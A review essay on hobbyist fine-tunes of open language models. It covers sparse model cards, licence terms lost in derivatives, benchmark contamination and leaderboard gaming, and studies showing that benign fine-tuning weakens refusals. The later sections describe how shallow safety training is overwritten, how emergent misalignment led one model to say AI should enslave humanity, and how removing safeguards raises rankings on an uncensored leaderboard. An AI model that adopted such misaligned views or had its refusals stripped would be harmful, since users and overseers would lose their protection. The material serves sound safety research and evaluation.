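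Others couldn't find a suitable test. The storytelling developer left standard benchmark results off the card, saying "You don't need math QA benchmarks for story writing", and judged new versions by giving them the same prompts and comparing their answers. This is a reasonable way to test the stories but, like Ines's tests on her own stories, it can't detect lost abilities or weakened refusals.

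Several participants measured whatever was easiest. One described toxicity and bias as far too hard to document because they vary between cultures. Tang and colleagues reply that researchers have measured both across cultures, so the obstacle is partly that makers don't know about existing tests. Training and support seem to help. One company developer's card described risks in detail because an ethics team had run the tests and helped write that section, support that a person working alone doesn't have. Chakraborti and colleagues similarly found that larger teams document risks more often.

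Some developers had reasons to withhold information. One had copyrighted material in the training data and feared legal trouble from distributing it. Developers in this position would give the size of a dataset but leave out details that might reveal a violation. Another developer asked "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses" when they could praise the model's potential. Company employees also worried about helping competitors, which is less likely to concern hobbyists.

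Participants disagreed about who was responsible for documenting a model's biases and proper uses. One saw no need to report biases that came from a published dataset, and assumed that someone else might be checking for them. Another's team pasted the same disclaimer on every card and held that "we just provide the files". A third feared that describing proper uses might make the developer liable for improper ones.

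Most of these reasons apply at least as strongly to hobbyists. But interviews with 17 people can't show how common each reason is, and makers who leave their model cards blank are the least likely to agree to an interview about them.

### Licences that change on the way down

A licence sets out what others may do with a model. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require little more than keeping the copyright and licence notices. Licences written for AI models often also prohibit particular uses, so they are one of the few ways a laboratory can pass on safety conditions to people who modify its models.

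Most models have no licence tag. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) put the share without one at almost 70%, compared with 62% in data that Stalnaker and colleagues collected two years earlier. The share is much lower among models that people use. Erfan and colleagues found that only 27% of models with over 100 downloads lacked a licence.

Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 parent–child pairs in which both models had a licence, and found that the licences differed in 15% of them, or about 48,000. They then arranged the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted these changes. Licences for Gemma and Llama models came near the start, most of the freer ones came later, and 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. Some agreement was inevitable because the researchers chose the order to fit the data, but they estimate that random changes would have produced only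 about 50%.

Google's Gemma licence, for example, required anyone who shared a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, and it prohibited uses such as sexual chatbots. When makers of Gemma derivatives changed the licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Suppose Ines releases a Gemma fine-tune under Apache 2.0, perhaps because she recognises the name in the menu. Someone who then builds an erotic chatbot on her model will think the licence allows it. But Ines could not waive Google's terms, so the builder may be breaking them without knowing.

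Model makers can spread mistakes by copying licence tags. Unsloth's 4-bit copy of Llama 3 had a Llama 2 licence tag in July 2024, according to a list by Stalnaker and colleagues. Anyone who copied that tag to one of the model's 2,363 descendants would have repeated the error.

A changed licence is not necessarily a violation. Some licences are compatible with each other, and lawyers still disagree about how copyright applies to trained models. Stalnaker and colleagues therefore call these changes "differences" rather than incompatibilities.

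*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that only 3.2% of the Hugging Face models it examined came with both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of applications on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code. The figure was 1.5% for models and datasets from major organisations on Hugging Face, so this carelessness is not limited to hobbyists.

Developers also drop licence terms when they build models into software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects. It found that in 35.5% of the steps from model to application, developers had replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. A laboratory's rules on use can therefore be missing from an application even if every fine-tuner copied them correctly.

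### Better cards and popularity

Wu and colleagues found that popular models had longer cards, more code examples and more links to GitHub and research papers. This held whether they compared the top 10% of their 66,909 models with the bottom 80% by downloads or by likes. They also trained a program to predict popularity from 31 features of each model. Given a random pair of one popular and one unpopular model, it ranked the popular one higher about 86% of the time for downloads and 85% for likes. Card length and other signs of thorough documentation were among the most useful features, along with model size and the number of files.

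This association could arise in several ways without good cards attracting users. A well-known laboratory has staff to write documentation and would get plenty of downloads anyway. A model may also become popular first, and its maker may then add answers to users' questions to the card. Wu and colleagues collected the cards and the popularity figures at the same time, so they can't tell which came first. Their program also did worse when they trained it on one kind of contributor or task and tested it on another, as one would expect if popularity depends on different things in different groups.

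The sample is weak evidence about ordinary hobbyist models, since the filters for size and likes kept only 2.5% of the hub. Testing whether a better card brings in users would require improving the cards of a randomly chosen group of fine-tunes and comparing their later downloads with those of similar models left alone. Even a positive result would only show that people like well-documented models. A maker can write a long card with excellent code examples and never check whether the model still refuses a dangerous request.

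## Benchmark tests of uploaded fine-tunes

Few makers publish test results, so judging the quality of hobbyist models means downloading many of them and asking them all the same questions. Kahana and colleagues did this with 2,026 models from four model trees. Most scored well below the best official release in their tree, but every tree also contained little-used models that scored above it.

Hugging Face tested far more models for its Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that ran from 2023 to 2025. Model makers could see the scores and work to raise them, which made high scores harder to trust.

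### How the models were chosen and tested

The four trees descend from Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. From each tree, Kahana and colleagues picked 400 fine-tunes, including the official releases, and up to 400 adapters. Each group of 400 consisted of the 300 most popular models and 100 others chosen at random. Most of the selected models were therefore popular ones, and the average for the whole hub could be lower.

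About a quarter of the fine-tunes failed to download or run, and only 1,208 of the 1,600 produced scores. In the Mistral tree, the oldest of the four, 160 out of 400 failed. Some uploads lacked part of their weights. Others were too old for the current version of Hugging Face's software, so they may have worked when their makers uploaded them. The study also includes 818 adapters, but their failure rate is unclear because some trees may have had fewer than 400 to choose from.

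The researchers asked each model 2,500 questions, 500 from each of five public tests:

- ARC-Challenge: school science questions
- Winogrande: short puzzles about what an ambiguous word refers to
- MMLU: multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects
- MBPP: short programs to write in Python
- GSM8K: school maths problems in words

Every model was run with and without its own system prompt, and the better score on each test was kept. This was generous to the models and reduced the risk of marking one down because of a poor set-up.

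### How good a typical derivative is

In all four trees, a model picked at random from the selection did much worse than the best official release.

| Tree | Models tested | Random pick | Best official release | Best derivative | Models above the official release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 479 | 58.8% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 650 | 59.9% | 78.3% | 79.1% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 280 | 43.1% | 55.6% | 69.6% | 22% |
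| Llama 3.1 8B | 617 | 60.1% | 71.3% | 74.7% | 6% |

The scores combine all five tests, and the figures for a random pick are averages over 100 draws. The last column is based on the official release's rank. Across the four trees, about 9% of the models scored higher than the official release.

Kahana and colleagues conclude that "the vast majority of uploads are low-quality or broken". In every tree, most models scored more than 10% below the best one. In the Qwen 7B tree, the official release scored within a point of the best model, so most models were at least seven points below the official release.

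The study compares each model with the best official release in the tree, which is probably an instruct version, rather than with its own parent, so the gap doesn't show that fine-tuning damaged all these models. A hobbyist may greatly improve a raw base model and still score below the laboratory's instruct version. The researchers also cut off multiple-choice answers at 50 tokens and maths and coding answers at 512, so a model that reasons at length may have been stopped before it reached an answer.

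Many makers weren't trying to do well on these tests. If Ines's horror model wrote much better stories than its parent but scored three points lower on school science, it would count as slightly worse in the study.

### Little-used models that beat the official releases

People might download official releases because they are the best models available, or because they can't tell which of the others are better. To find out which, Kahana and colleagues looked for "hidden gems", which they define as models that are outside the most-downloaded 1% of their tree, score in the tree's top 1%, and beat every model in the most-downloaded 1%. Each tree had a winner on each of the five tests and on the combined score, for 24 wins in all.

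The improvement was largest where the official release was weak. In the Mistral tree, the best derivative scored 80.7% on maths, compared with 40.6% for the official release. Two other Mistral winners have Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini in their names, which suggests their makers trained them on the output of newer commercial models. In the Qwen 7B tree, the best derivative gained only 0.8 points on the combined score. Qwen is now by far the most common parent, so the large gains on Mistral may be a poor guide to what a fine-tune of a recent model can achieve.

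The study's best-known result is that a rarely downloaded Llama model, Nvidia's OpenMath2-Llama3.1-8B, raised the maths score from 83.2% to 96.0%. The best general model in the Llama tree was built for South-East Asian languages by AI Singapore, a national research programme. The three named Mistral winners, for maths, coding and general ability, all come from an account called mlfoundations-dev, which appears to belong to a research group. The study sorted models by downloads, not by who made them, so it doesn't show how often hobbyists beat laboratories.

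The best coding model in the Qwen 7B tree was uncensored. Judging by its name, someone had made it from Qwen's own specialised coding model, and the repackager mlx-community had then uploaded a copy. Most of its coding skill probably came from Qwen. A person who chose a coding assistant by score alone could pick this model and would not learn from any of the five tests that its safeguards were gone.

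Documentation would hardly have helped anyone find the winners. Nineteen of the 24 had no test results on their cards, and three reported results only in South-East Asian languages. The other two were Nvidia's model and a Qwen 3B fine-tune that won on Python but whose card gave results for Fortran.

Kahana and colleagues propose testing models in rounds to find good ones. With an average budget of 50 questions per model, their program tests every model in a tree on the same 30 questions and keeps the best 100. It then tests those on more questions and drops the weaker ones until one is left. Over 100 trials, the model it chose ranked between second and fourth in its tree on average, with a fiftieth of the work of a full test. However, someone still has to download and load every model, and the program can find only the abilities that its questions measure.

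### How much of the lead is luck

A score on 500 questions is partly luck. If a model's true accuracy is p, the standard error of its score on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 500 questions, that is 1.3 percentage points when p = 0.9 and 2.0 when p = 0.7.

Choosing the highest scorer among several hundred models also tends to overstate its accuracy. If 600 models all had a true accuracy of 90% and their luck was independent, the best of them would score about 94%. The effect should be smaller in a real tree of fine-tunes, because most models are too far behind to win by luck. The models also answered the same questions, so an easy set of questions would have raised all their scores.

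Many of the smaller leads could still be luck. Seven of the 20 leads on single tests were under four points, including four of the five in the Qwen 7B tree. The model with the highest combined score in that tree, out of 650, led by 0.8 points, which is about one standard error for 2,500 questions. Its name suggests that it was trained to do household tasks in a text game, so there is no obvious reason for it to be better at science or maths. The model with the highest coding score in the Llama tree seems to be a medical model, since its name includes "sdoh", a common abbreviation for social determinants of health.

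Luck can't account for Nvidia's 12.8-point gain in maths or the 40-point gain in the Mistral tree, so some derivatives of Llama and Mistral were almost certainly better than the official releases at particular tasks. The evidence that every tree contained a better general model is weaker, especially for Qwen 7B. A model needs only a higher score, by any margin, to count as a hidden gem, so a search through hundreds of similar models will nearly always find one. Retesting the 24 winners on new questions would show how much of each lead was real, but the study reports no such test.

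It doesn't report checking the winners for contamination either. ARC, MMLU and GSM8K were part of the first Open LLM Leaderboard, and Hugging Face had already replaced them because they had become too easy for models, they contained errors, or there were signs of contamination.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face started the leaderboard after some of its engineers tried to reproduce the published results of several models and found it almost impossible. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*, developers released scores without the code behind them and mostly used the prompts and settings that gave their models the best chance of scoring well. For the leaderboard, Hugging Face tested every model on the same questions in the same order. Around 300,000 people used the leaderboard each month, and Hugging Face tested more than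 7,500 models for it in its first year.

Hobbyists could submit their models alongside those of Meta and Google, and some reached the top. *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let's make it steep again* (Fourrier, Habib and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft of the announcement, describes some of the leading models as the result of more than 20 steps of fine-tuning or merging. After so many steps, it was easy to lose track of what had gone into a model, particularly if someone had deleted one of the models it was built from.

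Contamination could then happen by accident. Fourrier and colleagues report several cases in which an ancestor model's training data had included material from GSM8K or from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The makers of the later models may not have known. A Hugging Face maintainer told users in a discussion thread that the team was "stretched quite thin" and had put its conversations about contamination on hold while it worked on other software.

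Makers could also inflate a score without training on any test questions. Some chose which models to merge by their results on the leaderboard's own tests. A hobbyist might make 50 merges, test them all, and use the best five as parents for the next 50. Each round favours models that happen to do well on those questions. Fourrier and colleagues thought this raised scores on the chosen tests without making the models better in real use, though they added that this needed more research.

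*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) measured this kind of score inflation. It calls a model contaminated if the model does better on a test than its results on similar questions would predict, whatever the cause. This definition is broader than the usual one because it includes merges that makers selected by score.

One group of researchers estimates score inflation by comparing a model's results on a well-known test with its results on a second test of the same skill. Because the second test may be harder or easier, they first run about 20 models from established developers on both to work out how the scores correspond. In their example, a model scores 60% on the second test, which corresponds to 37% on the original. It actually scores 72% on the original, so they estimate that 35 points of that are inflation. They checked the method on 61 models they had deliberately trained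 on test questions or reworded versions of them. When the second test consisted of newly generated questions, the method detected 98% of these models.

Dekoninck and colleagues then examined the three 7B models that led the leaderboard on 4 May 2024, which were Mistroll-7b-v2.2, Experiment26-7b and multi_verse_model. All three scored about 7 points higher on the maths test GSM8K than their answers to newly generated questions implied. When the researchers used other public tests for comparison instead, the estimated inflation was over 10 points for GSM8K, ARC and HellaSwag, a test in which models choose how a passage continues. The 7-point result is better evidence, since two public tests may measure slightly different skills. The GSM8K score of Microsoft's official Phi-2 appeared to be inflated by 39 points when compared with its score on another public maths test, probably because that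 test did not let it reason before answering.

The makers of these three models may not have caused all of the inflation. Mistral 7B, an official release, scored about 8 points too high on GSM8K by the same measure, and at least one of the three, Mistroll, seems from its name to be descended from it. Derivatives tend to resemble their ancestors. Using leaderboard results for up to 2,934 models, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) found in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* that knowing a model's parents helped predict its score.

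In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced all the tests with six harder ones. It also rescaled the scores so that random guessing would earn zero, let users vote on which models to test first, and added a hand-picked list of notable models. A few models that had done well on GSM8K scored almost zero on the new maths test. Contamination could explain this, but the new test also used competition problems, which are much harder.

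The new tests also showed that a model can lose abilities when a laboratory trains it further. Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct scored 4.9 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 19.7 for its base model. Hugging Face found that the chat versions of some models did considerably worse at maths than the base versions, apparently because they had become too wordy.

The second version lasted less than a year. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that the leaderboard had stopped taking submissions by 13 March 2025, after testing 4,576 models. The leaderboard's maintainers considered it obsolete because its tests didn't measure the reasoning and agent skills of newer models.

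### Whether contamination changes the rankings

Xiao and Cheng (2026) reach a much more reassuring conclusion in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*. They took the answers that Dekoninck and colleagues had published for 47 models on four tests, and ranked the models by their scores on the original questions and again by their scores on reworded versions. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. With newly generated questions instead of reworded ones, the correlation was 0.972.

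Contamination can inflate scores without changing the models' order, for example by adding five points to every score. The order changes only if some models gain more than others, and Xiao and Cheng found good evidence of this in just 3 of 188 combinations of model and test. When they added a model deliberately trained on GSM8K's test questions, it fell 17 places on the reworded version. So their method can detect a badly contaminated model, but few of the 47 models were badly contaminated.

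Those 47 models came from established developers' families, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and had up to 110 billion weights. Large and small models differ a lot in ability, so a few points of inflation will seldom change their order. The leaders of the Open LLM Leaderboard's 7B group were all the same size and had outscored thousands of other entries, so seven extra points on one test could easily decide their order.

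Rewording the questions may also miss the kind of inflation found in hobbyists' merges. Xiao and Cheng found that models trained on reworded test questions looked clean in this comparison, and that only newly generated questions exposed them. A merge chosen by test score would probably look clean too, because it hasn't memorised the original wording. The 7-point inflation in the three leading models also showed up against newly generated questions.

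Small differences in rank are unreliable even without contamination, because they can depend on the test's format. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 official models on MMLU with small format changes, such as reordering the answers or replacing the letters A to D with unusual symbols. Some models moved by up to eight places. A large gap between two models probably reflects a real difference, but a narrow lead at the top of a crowded table is weak evidence that a hobbyist's model is the best.

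### Rankings since the leaderboard closed

When the leaderboard closed, hobbyists lost a place to compare their models directly with official ones. In a Hugging Face post about the closure, burtenshaw recommended several other rankings. Chatbot Arena, which relies on people using the models, was the only general one. The others covered agents, models that interpret images, and reward models, which score other models' answers during training. One model maker complained in the replies that these rankings only included models from the big providers. The maker wasn't neutral, having claimed to have had the top Mistral 7B model on the old leaderboard, but none of the recommended rankings had the same purpose as that leaderboard.

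Hugging Face now encourages people to build their own leaderboards on its *OpenEvals* page. Leaderboards exist for languages such as Korean, Portuguese and Arabic, and they can reveal improvements that the usual English tests miss. A fine-tune that handles Portuguese much better than its parent may score no higher on MMLU.

For fiction and role-play, the closest equivalents are EQ-Bench and the Uncensored General Intelligence Leaderboard, which is listed on Hugging Face's *Hug Contributors Leaderboard*. EQ-Bench began as a test of how well a model judges the feelings of characters in a dialogue. Its maker later added creative-writing tests, in which another language model scores the stories. This makes it cheap to test many models, but the scores depend on the kind of writing the scoring model rates highly, and hobbyists could tune their models to produce it.

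The Uncensored General Intelligence Leaderboard measures how much information a model can provide about sensitive subjects and how readily it discusses them. A model that refuses less can therefore rank higher, which gives makers a reason to remove safeguards.

It is hard to know which of these rankings to trust. One page on Hugging Face ranks the leaderboards by likes and recent popularity, which are weak evidence of whether a test is accurate.

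Ines could learn more from a small test of her own. She could give readers 30 pairs of stories, each with one story from her model and one from its parent, without telling them which was which. If the two models were equally good, hers would win 21 or more of the 30 pairs only about 2% of the time.

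## Experiments and audits on safety after ordinary fine-tuning

A maker can weaken a model's refusals by accident, using training data that contain nothing harmful. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2024) brought this to wide attention in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, which first circulated in 2023. They found that a few examples designed to do harm could break a model's safeguards. They also trained Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers, and both models then gave more harmful answers on average.

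Customers trained their own versions of GPT-3.5 through an online service. In a policy brief on the paper, the research institute Stanford HAI (2024) warned that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. But the company running the service can add protections. When Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service for *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, its answers became less harmful, probably because OpenAI had added safeguards. A hobbyist who trains an open model at home has only the protections they choose to use.

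### How refusals weaken

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so an answer that opens with "I can't" will probably go on to refuse, and one that opens with "1." will probably list steps. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that standard safety training mostly affects these opening tokens. If so, a fine-tune that teaches the model to open every answer helpfully can easily overwrite the safeguard.

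Laboratories may be able to build deeper safeguards. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged form of safety training and measured how strongly it suppressed unsafe tokens at each position in an answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the effect averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard training. The models also resisted attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer, but these results don't show whether the safeguards would survive a hobbyist's fine-tune.

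Another possible explanation is that a fine-tuned model loses the ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight official chat models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, on harmless data to make 138 fine-tunes, mostly using 1,600 examples each. In 84 of the fine-tunes, the share of harmful requests that the model helped with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

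For each official model, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple formula that uses the numbers inside the model to score how harmful a request is. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to the fine-tunes. They took readings at the end of the user's request and again at the end of the chat template, just before the model picks the first token of its answer. At each point they calculated

d′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

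and divided the fine-tune's d′ by its parent's. A ratio of 1 means that the probe separates the two kinds of request as well as before.

At the end of the request, the ratio was between 0.97 and 1.13 for every fine-tune, even one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests, so the models still represented the difference. Just before the answer, however, the median ratio was 0.38 in the fine-tunes with weakened refusals and 0.87 in the others. Across all 138 fine-tunes, the ratio was lower where compliance had risen more, with a rank correlation of −0.87. In a set of runs that ended with weakened refusals, the median ratio had already fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, or about 200 examples.

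This supports the idea that the safeguard is shallow, since the signal fades at the point that determines how the model's answer begins. It isn't proof, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on one narrow task can also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and found that it became misaligned on many other questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), the model asserted in one answer that AI should enslave humanity. Emergent misalignment goes further than a weakened refusal because the model volunteers harmful views.

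Insecure code is harmful training data, but a hobbyist can use it unknowingly. Anyone who collects code from public projects to train a programming assistant will also collect security flaws, and few hobbyists could spot them in thousands of rows. Bad medical advice from an internet forum poses a similar problem.

Later work has tried to detect the effect and measure its size. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes fine-tunes on medical advice in which the researchers varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all, to test their method on changes of known strength. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) covers 84 LoRA training runs on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each run used only 1,000 examples, few enough for a hobbyist to manage, and the team checked for changes every ten steps. Both teams chose data they expected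 to cause misalignment, so their results don't show how often a hobbyist would cause it by accident.

### What makes the loss larger or smaller

The choice of data strongly affects how much fine-tuning weakens refusals. Cao and colleagues used each dataset to make 21 LoRA fine-tunes from seven parent models. Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21, Dolly in 18 and a set of coding instructions in 15. School maths and medical exam questions had little effect, except that the maths data raised compliance in one model, OLMo 2 13B, by 23 to 35 points. Full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA to the two models on which the team tried both.

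Fraser and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning made a model more harmful because of the answers in the training data or because of the training process itself. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but had a small Llama model write its own answers, then trained it on those. Its harmfulness score rose far less than after training on the original answers. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from training on unfamiliar answers. Earlier research that Fraser and colleagues cite found that examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats were the most harmful.

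Role-play is the largest single use of open models on OpenRouter, and training a model for it can weaken its refusals. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct separately for each of 95 characters. The models became better at role-play, but their average refusal rate fell from 98.5% to 74.8%. The model playing Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, used his jokey tone to justify harmful actions. Models that played villains lost more of their refusals than the others, so Ines has particular reason to test her horror narrator if she trains it on the voices of murderers.

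The effect of fine-tuning on safety can also depend on the language of the training data and the language of the test, so a maker who tests only in English could miss a problem. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, translated 1,000 harmless examples into eight languages and made hundreds of fine-tunes of six small models. A Portuguese fine-tune of Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as its parent did, while an English fine-tune of the same model hardly changed in English. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, trained the 3.35B model Tiny Aya on harmless English, Korean and Chinese instructions. Harmful answers became more common in Korean, with no detectable change in English. The increase in Korean also occurred when they left out the Korean examples.

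| Source | Parent and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, general instructions and coding, LoRA | 0.7% | 34–59% |
| Cao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, same data, full fine-tuning | 0.7% | 54–84% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, role-play, average of 95 characters | 1.5% | 25.2% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B, Hindi data, English test | 30.2% | 76.8% |
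| Hawkins and colleagues | Qwen3 0.6B, Hindi data, English test | 83.2% | 36.5% |
| Nikkumbh and colleagues | Tiny Aya 3.35B, three languages, Korean test | 5.2% | 17.9% |

Each percentage is the share of harmful requests that the model answered, failed to refuse, or answered in a way that a judge flagged. The studies used different requests and judges, so the percentages are mainly useful for comparisons within a row.

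Models trained to reason at length may also be less safe. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that two 1.5B reasoning models gave unsafe answers to 54–58% of requests, compared with about 6–22% for small instruct models from the Qwen and Llama families. The reasoning and instruct models are different releases, so the gap may have causes other than reasoning training.

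Taraghi and colleagues, who had collected nearly 50,000 adapter files for their safety experiment, found much smaller losses in safety. They tested four adapter methods used on Hugging Face: LoRA, prompt-tuning, a variant called P-tuning, and IA³, which learns to strengthen or weaken some of the model's internal signals. They used these methods to fine-tune 7B and 8B models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families on two datasets of chatbot conversations, with several training settings. After removing failed runs and models that could no longer hold a conversation, they had 235 fine-tunes. They gave each one 330 harmful requests and had another model judge whether the answers were safe.

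On average, the share of safe answers fell by 2.58 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. LoRA and IA³ mostly preserved or improved safety, while the two prompt-based methods tended to reduce it. Gemma was the only parent model whose fine-tunes were significantly less safe on average. Safety varied most among the fine-tunes of Mistral, which gave safe answers to only 55% of requests before fine-tuning, and LoRA and IA³ often made it safer. Across all models, answers became less safe on fraud, privacy, adult content and child abuse, but safer on malware.

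The average may even overstate the loss from typical adapters, since it weights the four methods similarly, while nearly all adapters on the hub use LoRA.

It is still unclear why LoRA did so much more damage in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. They used larger adapters (rank 16 instead of 4) and different data. Taraghi and colleagues used conversations in which chatbots had written the answers, so those answers may have resembled what the parent models would have written. This would fit the result that a model loses little when it trains on its own answers, but neither study isolates the cause.

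### How much a score moves by chance

Two fine-tunes made from the same data with the same settings can get quite different safety scores. Fraser and colleagues saved 150 checkpoints, or copies of a model at successive stages of training, while fine-tuning a 1B Llama model and a 7B Mistral model. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines random choices such as the order of the examples. They tested the checkpoints on 440 harmful requests. After four passes through the Dolly dataset, the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests in one run and 82% in another.

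Some of that difference came from the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At a temperature of 0.7, one model refused a request for racist abuse and told the user off, then wrote the abuse when it received the same request again. The Llama fine-tunes were also more harmful on average at 0.7 than at zero, while the Mistral ones showed no clear difference. Randomness in the answers doesn't explain everything, because Cao and colleagues tested their models without it and still found that three seeds typically differed by 5 points, and by 26 in the worst case.

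The size of the increase in harmfulness that Fraser and colleagues report is less certain. They describe their two starting models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the base versions. If they used those, part of the increase may come from the models learning to follow instructions.

A small test can easily mislead the maker of a fine-tune. Suppose Ines gives the same 100 harmful requests to her horror model and its parent, once each. The parent refuses 90 and her model refuses 84, so she concludes that her training weakened the refusals. The parent alone refused 10 of the requests, and her model alone refused 4. If her training had made no difference, each of these 14 disagreements would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time. If the models kept disagreeing in the same proportions, she would need about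 300 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of six percentage points.

A good result on 100 requests can be just as misleading. If her model gave no harmful answers, its true rate could still be as high as 3%. With a larger test, she would learn more about the file she plans to upload, which is what her users need to know. She still wouldn't know whether training on horror stories weakens refusals in general, since another run with a different seed might turn out differently.

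Very rare behaviour is even harder to measure. *A Calibrated Instrument* gives the example of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. In 1,000 answers, that is a change from four misaligned answers to nine, which could easily be due to chance.

Automatic classifiers that label answers as harmful can also be wrong. Nikkumbh and colleagues used one, then asked people to read some of the Korean answers without knowing which model had written them. Three native speakers from outside the team each found more harmful answers from the fine-tune, but the increases they found were only about 40% to 75% as large as the classifier's. One of the researchers, who read different samples, detected no increase. The classifier also flagged Korean answers to harmless questions more often for the fine-tune, by 5.5 percentage points, so it was probably reacting partly to their style.

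*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 official models, found that conclusions varied substantially with the benchmark and the judge. A low harm score can also mean that a model gave no usable answer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety* reports unsafe rates of 18.3% and 14.5% for the reasoning model VibeThinker-3B, but the tests recorded answers to only 64% and 82% of the requests, respectively.

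### Audits of models from the hub

Researchers have tested far fewer of the models that hobbyists upload. In an early audit of such models, *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) compared each of six official instruct models from Google, Meta and Microsoft with two fine-tunes from Hugging Face, chosen mainly by downloads. They gave every model 2,400 prompts, many of them chosen to provoke abuse, and used a classifier to mark answers that attacked people for characteristics such as their religion or ethnic origin.

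Toxic answers became more common in eight of the 12 fine-tunes and less common in four. The largest rise was in a version of Microsoft's Phi-3, from 3.5% to 10.0%. None of the four falls exceeded 0.3 percentage points, or about seven answers, so the evidence for rises is stronger. A German fine-tune of Llama 3.1 showed a more convincing fall on the 1,000 most provocative prompts, giving toxic answers to 5.7%, compared with 7.2% for its parent. The rate for a Chinese fine-tune of the same model rose to 10.2%.

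A fine-tune's intended purpose was a poor predictor of how often it gave toxic answers. An uncensored version of Llama 2 gave toxic answers to 10.0% of prompts, up from 6.3% before fine-tuning, but the rate for an uncensored Gemma 2 rose only from 0.6% to 0.8%. None of the 12 model cards reported a safety test.

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell also trained the official models on Dolly themselves. The share of toxic answers from the instruct version of Gemma 2B rose from 1.1% to 8.8%. The figure for Google's base model was 5.0%, so in this case the fine-tune did more than undo Google's safety training.

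Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, ran a newer audit with a wider set of tests. From a census of models with 1 to 2 billion weights, ranked by number of derivatives, they picked four parents with about 2,700 tagged derivatives between them. A language model scored the derivatives' cards for documentation, and the researchers reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. Their main panel has 14 models from two trees, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, and they ran supplementary tests on five 8B and five 27B models. The 14 include the two official instruct models and a raw Llama base model, which leaves 11 fine-tunes.

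The panel deliberately includes unsafe models. Judging by their names, one is a Llama model whose maker removed its refusals and another is a Qwen model trained on harmful data. The panel therefore can't show how often ordinary makers weaken a model's safety by accident.

Eight of the 11 fine-tunes scored lower than their official parent on safety, and three scored higher. Han and Takahashi report an average safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group, but they count the raw base model as a fine-tune. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points and the median is 2.0. Excluding it also reduces the average loss on cyber misuse, meaning help with hacking and similar requests, from 4.8 points to 0.6. General ability declined in all 11 fine-tunes.

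Here too, a model's name and apparent purpose were poor predictors of its safety. Sushi-Coder, which seems to be for programming, lost 13.5 points on safety and was the least safe of the four Qwen fine-tunes. The Llama model without refusals lost only 1.9 points, and the Qwen model trained on harmful data lost 2.7.

### How the two kinds of evidence compare

In both experiments and audits, fine-tuning made some models safer but more of them less safe, and the outcome depended heavily on the parent model. The size of the losses differed. In the experiments, fine-tuning on some harmless datasets raised compliance with harmful requests by 50 points or more, while most of the fine-tunes in the audits changed by only a few points.

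The experiments may still be accurate. The first audit measured toxic language, which can stay rare even in a model that never refuses a request. The second averaged the results of several tests. Some of these measured resistance to manipulation, and official models of this size may already fail them. Makers of real fine-tunes also use different data and settings, which they seldom disclose, so an audit can't trace a change to its cause.

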